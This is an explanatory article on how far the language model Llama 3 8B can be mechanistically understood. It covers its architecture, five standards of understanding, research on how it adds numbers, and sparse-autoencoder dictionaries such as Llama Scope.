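# How completely can a small language model such as Llama 3 8B be understood?

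## Llama 3 8B and what complete understanding would mean

Llama 3 8B is a language model with eight billion parameters that Meta released on 18 April 2024. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and by repeating that step it can write prose, answer questions, do arithmetic and produce code. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes parameters, also called weights, as numbers that describe the connections inside a neural network. Their values determine whether the model produces gibberish or fluent text, and anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download them all.

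Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network by the computations its internal parts carry out. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the aim as turning what a network has learned into "human-understandable algorithms and concepts". How completely a model of eight billion parameters can be understood depends partly on what "understanding" means, and researchers use the word for at least five different achievements.

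Llama 3 8B is easy to confuse with Llama 3.1 8B, a July 2024 model with the same layer structure but different weights. Much of the recent research uses the later model. All the results in Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), come from the 3.1 models, which the paper calls "Llama 3" for brevity. "Instruct" in a model's name means that Meta tuned that version for chat.

### One token's path through the model

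A program called a tokenizer first cuts the unfinished sentence "The parents" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list of 128,256. English tokens average just under four characters, but this example treats each word as one token. The model looks up each token's list of 4,096 numbers in an embedding table. That list is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to.

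The stream passes through 32 layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron). Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a study of Llama 3.1 8B, write the effect of a layer as a plain sum:

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

No layer overwrites the stream. A later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

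Attention is the only place where information moves between tokens. Each layer has 32 attention heads, and each head turns the stream at "parents" into a query, a list of 128 numbers. It also computes two more lists of the same length, a key and a value, for "parents" and for every earlier token. To score each token, the head multiplies the query and that token's key entry by entry, sums the products and divides by the square root of 128. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. If the weights were 0.3 for "The" and 0.7 for "parents", the head's output would be 30% of the first token's value plus 70% of the second's. A final matrix maps the result back to 4,096 numbers. Each group of four heads shares its keys and values to save memory.

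The MLP works on each token separately. It has 14,336 neurons of a gated kind called SwiGLU, which Noam Shazeer proposed in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). One neuron computes

activation = Swish(g · x) × (u · x), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the token's stream after a rescaling step, g and u are two lists of 4,096 weights that belong to this neuron, and the dot means multiplying entry by entry and summing. The neuron then adds its activation times a third list, d, to the stream. Suppose that g · x is 2 and u · x is −3. Swish(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is about −5.3, and the neuron pushes the stream strongly in the direction opposite to d. If g · x were −4, Swish would give about −0.07 and the activation would shrink to about 0.2, because the gate is nearly shut. An open gate allows large activations of either sign, which matters when people try to describe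 what a neuron is for.

After the last layer, the model takes only the stream of the last token, "parents", rescales it once more and multiplies it by an output matrix. This gives 128,256 raw scores, or logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns them into probabilities. A program then picks a token, say "are", appends it to the text and runs the model again.

A copy of Llama 3 8B's configuration file on Hugging Face, a hosting site for AI models, lists the dimensions needed to count the model's parts.

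| Part | Number | Weights | Share of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs | 458,752 neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers) | 5.64 billion | 70% |
| Attention | 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers) | 1.34 billion | 17% |
| Token embeddings | two tables (input and output) of 128,256 rows | 1.05 billion | 13% |

The rescaling steps add about 266,000 weights, bringing the total to 8.03 billion. Each MLP neuron has 12,288 weights, in three lists of 4,096. Lecturers at Tsinghua University also calculate 5.64 billion weights for the MLPs, so an account of Llama 3 8B that covered only attention would leave out most of the model's weights.

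### Why readable weights are not an explanation

Everything in the previous paragraphs is public and exact. A person could recompute any output by hand, and in that narrow sense nothing about the model is hidden. But the description covers only the architecture, which Meta's engineers designed, and it would fit a freshly initialised network that produces gibberish equally well. The model's abilities are in the values of its weights, which no engineer chose. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

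A single weight has no meaning on its own. Suppose the 2,000th entry of some neuron's list g is 0.013. Its effect depends on what the 2,000th entry of the stream stands for, which depends on everything earlier layers added there. The neuron's contribution matters only through what later layers do with it. If every step were linear, one could multiply the matrices together and collapse all 32 layers into one. Swish, softmax and the product inside each neuron rule that out, because they can make the same weight decisive for one sentence and irrelevant for the next.

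Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, compare understanding a model to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The comparison helps only up to a point, because a compiled program once had source code, written by a person who thought in steps that other people can follow, and nobody knows whether a trained network has an equivalent. It is also risky to guess how a model does a task from how humans do it. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that image models tend to recognise elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape. They also mention that a language model 1% the size of GPT-3 beats humans at predicting the next token, which suggests that it probably doesn't process text the way a human reader does.

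### Features, circuits and ways to test them

A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. Rai and colleagues give "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" as features that a model might extract for the token "dog". A direction in the stream is a pattern across its 4,096 numbers. The more of that pattern the stream contains, the more strongly the feature is present.

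Many neurons in many networks look polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. For example, a polysemantic neuron might activate on both French recipes and baseball scores. Such neurons are harder to understand than neurons that each stand for one feature. Researchers disagree about how common they are in models like Llama 3 8B.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping their directions. A flat sheet of paper has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can represent three features as arrows at 120 degrees to each other. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, then measuring along its own arrow gives 1 and measuring along either of the others gives −0.5. A threshold at zero removes the false readings. The scheme fails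 when several features are present at once, so it suits rare features. In 4,096 dimensions, two directions picked at random are almost perpendicular, with a typical overlap of about 1/64, so a huge number of features can coexist with little interference.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry matches one feature.

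Features are what the network represents. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that uses features and accounts for one behaviour. Rai and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit that earlier researchers found in a toy model. In their example, a text mentions "Mr Dursley" and later breaks off after "Mr D". One attention head records, at the token "urs", that the previous token was "D". When "D" appears again, a second head finds that record and raises the score of "urs". Together the two heads continue repeated sequences, whatever their content.

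Researchers test whether a proposed circuit is real by ablation, which means switching a component off, or fixing it at its average value, and seeing what changes. If fixing one neuron at its average makes the model continue "The parents" with "is" instead of "are", the neuron mattered for getting the verb right. Setting a component to zero is simpler, but the average is usually safer, because zero may be a value that the component never takes in normal use, and the rest of the model can then malfunction for reasons unrelated to the question.

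Faithfulness is the share of a behaviour that survives when everything outside the proposed circuit is ablated. Arora and colleagues define it as

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

where each term is the average score on the task over a set of examples, and "nothing" is the score with every component ablated. For "The parents", a natural score is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Suppose that this difference is 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated and 3.3 when only the circuit runs normally. The faithfulness is then (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.8.

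Researchers often also run the reverse test, ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. If the difference then falls to 1.2, the same formula gives 0.2, so a fifth of the behaviour has some other source. Arora and colleagues call this second number completeness, which is somewhat confusing because a perfect circuit scores 0. Both numbers are averages over chosen examples, so a circuit can score 0.95 on sentences about parents and athletes and still be a poor account of how the model picks verbs in a legal contract.

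### Five standards of understanding

With these terms, one can state what people might mean by understanding Llama 3 8B. The standards below run from weak to strong.

1. Explaining one behaviour. Someone picks a narrow task and finds a circuit with high faithfulness that leaves little of the behaviour behind when ablated. Within its scope this can be rigorous, but the scope is small. In the verb-agreement tests of Arora and colleagues, the researchers search for each circuit on 300 pairs of sentences and check it on 40 more built from the same template.

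2. Describing every part. Each neuron and each attention head gets a statement of what activates it and what it does to the output. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposing the network, describing the components and validating the descriptions, and a catalogue can fail at any of these. Neurons may be the wrong pieces to describe. "Words related to law" may be roughly right and still useless for telling how strongly a neuron responds to "verdict". And even an accurate catalogue is a parts list, which need not explain how the parts combine.

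3. Swapping parts for their descriptions without losing performance. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, proposes this test in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Someone, or another model, reads the description of a component and guesses its activation on a given text. The guesses then replace the real activations. If the descriptions capture what matters, the model should work as well as before. This is much harder than it sounds, because small errors in one layer feed into the next and there are 32 layers. Gao writes that the strongest metrics researchers can devise give every existing technique a score of "precisely zero", so the field makes do with weaker ones.

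4. Predicting behaviour on new and rare inputs. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals with it. The first half of that definition is very demanding. A description that works on ordinary text can miss a mechanism that comes into play once in ten million prompts, and for safety those may be the prompts that matter.

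5. Deriving performance from the weights alone. ARC, the Alignment Research Center, sets out this standard in ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of tiny networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The usual way to learn how accurate a model is is to run it on many examples. ARC wants an estimate that follows deductively from the model's structure. If a model must choose among ten numbers, 10% is such an estimate, though a crude one. A better one should come at least as close to the truth as random sampling does for the same amount of computing.

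ARC also has a stricter criterion, called surprise accounting. It adds up, in bits, how surprising the checks made in building the explanation were and how surprising the model's true accuracy remains given the explanation. ARC considers a model fully understood only if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. An exhaustive list of cases fails this test for any deep network, because the number of cases grows too quickly with depth.

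Applying ARC's standard to a language model raises a problem that doesn't arise for ARC's tiny networks. The inputs in ARC's main case study are random numbers from a known distribution. Llama 3 8B's performance is measured on human text, and nobody has a mathematical description of human text to use in the derivation. Even a perfect understanding of the weights would therefore not meet the standard without a model of the data.

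The ordering is also loose. A model whose parts have all been replaced with descriptions could match the original on average and still go wrong on rare inputs. ARC's standard does not strictly require that a person understand anything, because a program could derive the right number through steps no one can follow. ARC says its approach is perhaps not best described as "interpretability".

One reader who replied to Gao's essay considers full human understanding unattainable in principle. The commenter argues that "Reality is very detailed" and that AI systems inherit more of that detail than a person can hold. Asking only one question at a time doesn't help, in the commenter's view, because a fully reliable answer requires showing that no structure elsewhere in the network overturns it. Gao grants that full understanding might not be possible but thinks the measurable progress is worth having.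 The objection seems strong against predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs. It has less force against replacing parts of the network with descriptions, because a computer can store half a million descriptions and nobody has to keep them all in mind at once.

### Why researchers study models of this size

Any of the five standards would be easier to meet on a smaller network. Llama 3 8B and its relatives are attractive subjects because they are about as small as a model can be while still doing many of the things people want explained, and because outsiders can examine their internals.

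Ablation requires access to a model's internals, which companies that sell a model only as an online service do not normally give. Meta publishes the weights of Llama 3 8B under a licence with some conditions, such as requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up about 16 billion bytes, and PaddleNLP's *Meta-Llama-3-8B Files* lists four weight files that come to 15 GB. That fits on one high-end consumer graphics card. According to Meta's model card, training took more than 15 trillion tokens and 1.3 million hours of processor time on H100 chips, or almost 150 years on a single chip. University groups could not repeat that training, but they can examine the trained model's internals.

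People also build more tools for popular models. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, presents a public chat interface that pairs Llama 3 8B Instruct with a sparse autoencoder, so users can try the method themselves. For Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues could use autoencoders from a public collection called Llama Scope instead of training their own.

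Llama 3 8B has real but modest abilities. In Meta's own tests, the base model correctly answered 66.6% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and 78.5% of those in a trivia benchmark. The Instruct version solved 79.6% of the school-level word problems and 62.2% of the short programming tasks it was given. To do this, a network must store facts, combine them and carry out something like arithmetic. The tiny networks in ARC's collection do nothing comparable.

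Llama 3 8B is nonetheless an old and weak model by the standards of late 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, marks it as deprecated in *Llama 3 Instruct 8B*. It scores 29.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions where guessing would give 25%. It scores 5.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test across many disciplines, and zero on Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of command-line tasks. Newer small models are far better. In *Qwen3.8 27B*, Artificial Analysis gives that open model, released in August 2026 and a little over three times the size of Llama 3 8B, 52 points on its general index, against a median of 9 for comparable models. On 4 December 2026, merve and Yakefu (2026) introduced a further generation, meant to run on users' own devices, in *Welcome Qwen 4*.

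There is less to explain in Llama 3 8B than in many newer models, because it takes only text and answers without first writing out long reasoning. But an explanation of it is useful for other models only to the extent that they share its mechanisms. Rai and colleagues use the term "universality" for the question of whether similar features and circuits form in different models. If they do, researchers can learn something about current models by studying an obsolete one. Otherwise, each new model needs its own explanation almost from scratch. That could include even Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same number and arrangement of parts as Llama 3 8B but different weights.

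## How the model adds numbers

Addition is one of the skills researchers have traced most closely in Llama 3 8B. It is easy to test because every sum has one right answer and researchers can generate as many questions as they like. The tokenizer also helps by representing each whole number from 0 to 999 as one token, so after "77+87=" the model has to produce "164" in one pass through its 32 layers, without writing down intermediate steps.

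Two studies give different accounts of how the model adds numbers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) concludes that Llama 3 8B and three other models combine a large number of crude rules. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) concludes that Llama 3.1 8B and two older models turn numbers into angles and add the angles.

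### Finding the circuit

Nikankin and colleagues gave the model bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300. Llama 3 8B gets 97% of the additions right. To find the parts responsible, they used activation patching, running the model on one prompt while overwriting one component's activation with its value from another prompt. For example, they might run "226 − 68 =" but give one attention head the output it had on "21 + 17 =". If the probability of 158 falls and that of 38 rises, the head carries information that affects the answer. They repeated this for every head and MLP at every token, using only problems that the model answers correctly.

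Six of the model's 1,024 attention heads are enough for addition, and three of those six are used in all four arithmetic operations. With layers numbered from 0 to 31, head 21 in layer 16 copies the first number to the "=" token, head 13 in layer 15 copies the second number, and head 2 in layer 2 copies the operator.

The MLPs do most of the calculation. The layer 0 MLP processes each number separately and adds information about it. For example, one of its neurons activates for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8. The middle and late MLPs act at the "=" token. The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the answer from the residual stream at each layer. It succeeded only at the last token and only from layer 16 onwards, when information about both numbers has reached that token.

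With six heads and all the MLPs, the circuit has a faithfulness of 0.97 for addition, 0.98 for subtraction and 0.96 for division. Multiplication needs 20 heads to reach 0.90. Faithfulness is based on the logit of the right answer divided by the highest logit of any token, so it doesn't measure the share of problems the circuit solves. If the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, the model gets the sum wrong, but the ratio is still 0.95 before rescaling.

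A circuit that includes every MLP leaves most of the model's weights unexplained, so Nikankin and colleagues patched neurons one at a time and ranked them. In layers 16 to 31, keeping about 200 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer and fixing the rest at their averages was enough for high faithfulness. That is about 3,200 neurons, or 0.7% of the model's total.

### Neurons that follow rules

The researchers then plotted each important neuron's activation against the two numbers in the problem, and many of the plots showed a recognizable pattern. Neuron 12439 in layer 24 activates for subtractions with results between 150 and 180. Neuron 2919 in layer 31 activates for sums with a 6 in the tens place and raises the logits of tokens such as 164, 163 and 464. Neuron 1463 in layer 17 responds to operands that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Neurons like this one, which depend on the operands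 separately, often supply information to later layers instead of promoting an answer directly.

An automatic procedure matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one such rule. The standard for a match was fairly loose. For a rule that covers 1,000 problems, at least 60% of the 1,000 problems that most activated the neuron had to fit the rule.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, applied the same procedure to addition in Llama 3 8B. They looked at neurons that matter whether the problem appears as an equation, as Python code or as a word problem. These are the commonest types of rule when the model is solving equations:

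| Type of rule | Example | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Digit pattern in the answer | The tens digit is 6 | 808 |
| Remainder of the answer | The answer is even | 596 |
| Range of the answer | The answer is between 150 and 180 | 387 |
| Digit pattern in an operand | The second number ends in 8 | 222 |
| Range of an operand | The first number is below 100 | 167 |

One neuron can count towards several rows.

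No single rule picks out the answer, but their effects add up in the residual stream. Take 77 + 87, and suppose that four rules each add 1 to the logit of every number that fits:

| Rule | 164 | 169 | 154 | 264 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tens digit is 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remainder 4 when divided by 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | **4** | 3 | 3 | 3 |

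Every rule also supports some wrong answers, but the right answer gets the most support in total. In the real model, hundreds of neurons take part and their contributions are unequal.

Nikankin and colleagues tested this account with two kinds of knock-out. They first set all the neurons of one rule type to zero. Accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and generally fell less on other problems. The model still solved most of the problems that fit the rule, which makes sense if several other rules support the same answer.

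For the other test, the researchers worked out which rules apply to each problem's numbers and removed neurons labelled with those rules. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons with irrelevant labels. In Pythia-6.9B, an older model of similar size, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. This is better evidence for the account than the faithfulness score, because it tests whether the labels can be used to predict which neurons a particular problem depends on. But the researchers never ran the model with the neurons replaced by their rules, which Leo Gao's replacement test would require.

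The rules also apply to problems that are not written as bare equations. In the late layers, Naganna and colleagues kept only the neurons shared by all three formats, leaving attention and the earlier layers intact. With roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer, faithfulness for addition came close to that of the full model. They also took problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction.

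Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. The 97% figure for the repair is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the copied activations already contain the right answer and would probably fix the output whatever had gone wrong earlier. The labels also shift somewhat between formats, with only 53.9% of the shared addition neurons receiving exactly the same rule types in all three.

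### Numbers as angles

Kantamneni and Tegmark started with how a model represents a single number. They recorded the residual stream at the token for each number a from 0 to 99 and fitted the formula

stream(a) ≈ C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with one cosine and one sine for each of T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The bracket contains nine values, which the fitted matrix C maps into the model's coordinates. The first value grows with a. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle that repeats every T numbers, so when T is 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 77 share the same position. A circle combined with a steady rise makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The formula describes a generalised helix, which combines four circles with a single steady rise.

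To add two numbers, the model would turn each dial by the second number's angle. For 77 + 87 the dials read as follows:

| Period | Angle of 77 | Angle of 87 | Angle of the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | Even |
| 5 | 144° | 144° | 288° | Remainder 4 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 252° | 144° | Ends in 4 |
| 100 | 277.2° | 313.2° | 230.4° | Ends in 64 |

The linear part of the helix is needed only to distinguish 164 from 64. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this method the Clock algorithm, a name that comes from work on small networks trained only on modular addition.

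The other dials are useful because neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the dial with period 100, so a little noise could turn 64 into 65. On the dial with period 2, those numbers are 180 degrees apart. The straight part alone would be even worse. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that adding along the best-fitting line would solve under 20% of sums with answers up to 100. GPT-J itself solves more than 80% of them.

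To test whether the model uses the helix, the researchers gave GPT-J a problem with a different first number and replaced the residual stream at that number's token with the nine-value helix fit for the correct number. This raised the logit of the correct answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the real activations and 3.09 when they used a polynomial fit with the same number of terms. They also fitted periodic formulas to the inputs of the 4,587 most important neurons and fixed the other neurons at their averages. The fitted inputs gave roughly 75% of the performance of the real ones, so this part of the account has passed a limited replacement test in GPT-J.

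The theory fits Llama 3.1 8B less well than GPT-J, although Llama solves 98.0% of these sums and GPT-J only 80.5%. The helix describes the operands in Llama, but at the last token, where the helix for the sum should appear, the fit has less influence on the answer than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark show this gap in a graph but do not quantify it. They suspect that Llama's gated neurons make additional methods possible, but they did not trace its heads or neurons.

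### How far the accounts agree

The two worked examples contain much of the same information. A dial with period 2 that points to 0° is equivalent to the rule "the answer is even", and the dial with period 5 gives the remainder when the answer is divided by 5. To that extent, the accounts describe different levels. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how the stream encodes numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe what single neurons do. But they disagree about whether the whole mechanism should be called an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues call it an unordered collection of rules and regard periodic features as only part of it.

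The best evidence that the two can be combined comes from Llama 3.1 8B. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) located the directions in the stream that hold the sum and found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, that write strongly to them. These neurons fall into groups that activate with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the dial with the same period.

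For "four hours after 18:00", the neurons in a group contribute arrows in several directions on their dial, and these add up to an arrow at the angle for 22. The group computes this angle together, although a single neuron can look as if it follows a rule of its own. For example, one of the two neurons with period 2 activates when both numbers being added are even.

Accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24% when the researchers set these 28 neurons to zero, but only to 86% when they set the other 14,308 neurons in the layer to zero instead. The model also uses these 28 neurons for questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked for the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from such questions into ordinary sums, the model answered with the expected number, or that number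 plus 100, in over 60% of cases.

Feucht and colleagues caution that the mechanism may not exist in other models, which could include Llama 3 8B. Some of Llama 3 8B's neurons also match the helix's periods poorly. For example, Nikankin and colleagues list a subtraction neuron in layer 29 that responds to results divisible by 8, but the helix has no period of 8.

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) give a third description, this one from Llama 3 8B. They looked for separate groups of neurons that handle the units, tens and hundreds. In their main example, the model is solving 347 + 231 = 578, and they replace the units group's activations with those from 261 + 512 = 773. Only the last digit of the answer changes, giving 573. Across 200 pairs of additions, the model gave the intended answer, with only the targeted digit swapped, in 51% of cases for the units, 33%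 for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

These groups are large, taking up an average of about 60% of the MLP neurons in each layer examined. They show that the digits are partly separable, but reveal little about how the model computes each one. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the rule-like neurons are parts of the digit groups. In a small inspection, they found a neuron for even results in the units group and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. This also fits the dials, because the dial with period 10 shows the last digit. However, nobody has derived one description from another in a single model, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still calls a unified understanding of arithmetic an open problem.

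### Wrong answers and missing steps

No study reports what share of Llama's correct sums could be reproduced from the study's description alone, and mistakes are even less well explained. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B gets right with 50 that it gets wrong. On average, more rule neurons matched the failures than the successes, although the researchers had suspected that too few rules apply to the failures. The matching neurons supported the right answer slightly less in the failures, but this average difference is too small to predict which sums will go wrong.

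Kantamneni and Tegmark found a clearer pattern in GPT-J's errors. Its wrong numerical answers are exactly 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and exactly 10 too high in 27.9%. The low answers were no more common when the units digits added up to more than ten, which suggests that forgotten carries don't cause them. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the errors to the last stage, where the model turns the helix into a token, because a dial with period 10 supports 154 and 174 as strongly as 164. They did not analyze Llama 3.1 8B's errors this way. On the calendar questions, Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B has often computed the right sum even when it names the wrong month. Copying its activations into an addition problem revealed that sum in 63% of these cases. Many of these errors therefore arise in the conversion to a month, which the researchers did not trace.

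The digit account does not fully explain carrying. Baeumel and colleagues identified their groups using only sums without carries. They then overwrote the units group in 347 + 231 with activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. The model's output shifted mainly towards 572, which has the new last digit but no carry, and much less towards 582, which includes the carry. Some other part of the model, which they did not find, must handle carries. The angle account needs no separate step for carrying, because the dial with period 100 covers the tens and units digits together, but that dial has to be precise.

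*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed theory of carrying for a different model, Qwen3-4B. In the experiments, Qwen adds three ten-digit numbers, writing the sum one digit at a time from the left. In a shorter example, 123 + 392 + 136, the first digit of the answer depends on the carry from the last two columns. These come to 151, or 1.51 hundreds, so the carry is 1. According to the theory, the model holds a noisy estimate of such a value and rounds it down. Errors are then most likely when the true value is close to a whole number, because a little noise can push 0.99 above 1. The theory doesn't transfer directly to Llama 3 8B, which can write three digits in one token. The Llama experiments all kept to answers below 1,000, so they don't show how the model carries from one token to the next.

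The angle account is also missing its central step. Adding two angles requires multiplication, as in cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate where GPT-J does this. A gated neuron in Llama seems well suited to it, because it multiplies two readings of the stream. Feucht and colleagues found that for calendar questions, about 17 of their 28 neurons use the gate to read one input and the other weight list to read the second. But for ordinary sums, all 28 mix the two inputs in both readings, and it is much harder to follow how they arrive at the correct angle.

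## Learned dictionaries of the model's internal activity

Researchers could trace addition because they knew in advance which quantities to look for, such as the last digit of the answer or its rough size. For most text, nobody has a list of such quantities. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to produce one automatically. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations, and people or other models then work out what each entry stands for.

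### Training a dictionary

Take a dictionary of 32,768 entries for the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, multiplies the stream x by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and sets negative results to zero. This turns the 4,096 numbers of the stream into 32,768 activations, f₁, f₂ and so on, one for each entry. The second half, the decoder, has a direction v for each entry and adds up these directions in proportion to the activations:

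reconstruction = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b

where b is the same for every token. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them, over many tokens of text, to bring the reconstruction close to x. That goal alone would be useless. With eight times as many entries as dimensions, the autoencoder could copy x perfectly by using thousands of meaningless entries at once. An early recipe therefore charges for activity and minimises

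squared length of (x − reconstruction) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

where λ sets the price. This charge, the L1 penalty, leaves only a few entries active on each token, but it also tends to make the reconstruction too weak, because smaller activations cost less. Two newer designs enforce sparsity differently. A TopK autoencoder keeps the K largest activations, say 50, and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU autoencoder gives each entry a threshold and zeroes any activation below it.

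None of these rules requires the entries to be meaningful. The reason to hope they will be is the superposition hypothesis, which says that the stream is a sum of a few features from a very large stock. If that is true, the best sparse description of the stream should use those features.

A transcoder also has an encoder and a decoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas an autoencoder trained on the MLP's output reconstructs that output. The encoder weights of a transcoder entry show what in the stream activates it, and the decoder direction shows what it then adds to the stream, so researchers can use transcoders to follow a calculation through an MLP. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) also reports that transcoder entries score better than sparse autoencoder entries on automatic tests of how easy they are to describe.

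### Measuring quality

Researchers usually measure sparsity by the average number of active entries per token, often written L0, and accuracy by the fraction of variance unexplained. Suppose x is (3, 4, 1) and the reconstruction is (3, 4, 0). The squared error is 1 and the squared length of x is 26, so about 4% is unexplained. Many researchers first subtract the average activation from x. This is stricter, because a reconstruction that captures only this average then explains none of the variance.

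A small error can still do harm if later layers depend on the missing part. Researchers therefore put the reconstruction back into the model in place of the real activations and let the remaining layers run. They can then measure the rise in loss, where loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a text. Or they can compare the model's full set of probabilities before and after, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives 80% to "are" and 20% to "were", and the altered one gives 60% and 40%, then

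KL = 0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.4) ≈ 0.09

KL divergence is zero when the replacement and the original make identical predictions. It is a better test than average loss of whether the replacement behaves like the original, because a model can keep the same average loss while making different predictions.

### Llama Scope

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) is the main public collection for a model of this kind, with 256 dictionaries trained on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Each of the 32 layers has dictionaries for the stream after the layer, the attention output and the MLP output, as well as a transcoder for the MLP, all in two sizes of 32,768 and 131,072 entries. Together they have 21 million entries, or about 46 for every neuron in the model. Goodfire's chat demonstration for Llama 3 8B Instruct, also from 2024, was an early use of the method.

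The training text came from SlimPajama, a public mixture of web pages, code, books and scientific papers, with each document cut to 1,024 tokens. He and colleagues used the TopK rule with K = 50 and afterwards replaced it with a threshold that leaves 50 entries active on average. In three layers that they compared directly, this design reconstructed the activations at least as well as the L1 penalty did, using about 50 active entries instead of about 150. At the same sparsity, larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations better.

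When He and colleagues replaced the stream after layer 15 with a reconstruction from one of the larger dictionaries, the model's loss rose by 0.162. This means that, on a typical token, the model gives the correct continuation about 15% less probability, which is a substantial drop for a replacement at just one of 32 layers. They tested one dictionary at a time, whereas Leo Gao's replacement test would require replacements throughout the model at once.

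The dictionaries also worked quite well on the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B. On a set of chat histories, the same reconstruction raised the loss by only 0.090, although He and colleagues attribute the smaller increase to chat being less sensitive to errors. On documents of 8,192 tokens, eight times the training length, the reconstruction error for the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data.

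To test whether the entries mean anything, He and colleagues sampled 768 from the smaller dictionaries of three layers, half of them trained with TopK and half with the L1 penalty. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the 20 texts that activated each entry most, and it described the pattern and rated its consistency from 1 to 5. They also checked some entries by hand and found that about 10% had no discernible pattern. The other 90% do not necessarily have precise meanings, because the manual check did not distinguish a rating of 2, which means only a broad theme that lacks structure, from a rating of 5. GPT-4o also received only the texts with the strongest activations, so its descriptions may not fit the weaker ones.

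### Entries that depend on the random seed

If the entries were the model's own features, training a second dictionary should recover them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained TopK dictionaries on the same text in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the entries of two dictionaries to maximize the average similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Random directions in the stream would score close to 0, so this threshold is stricter than it may sound.

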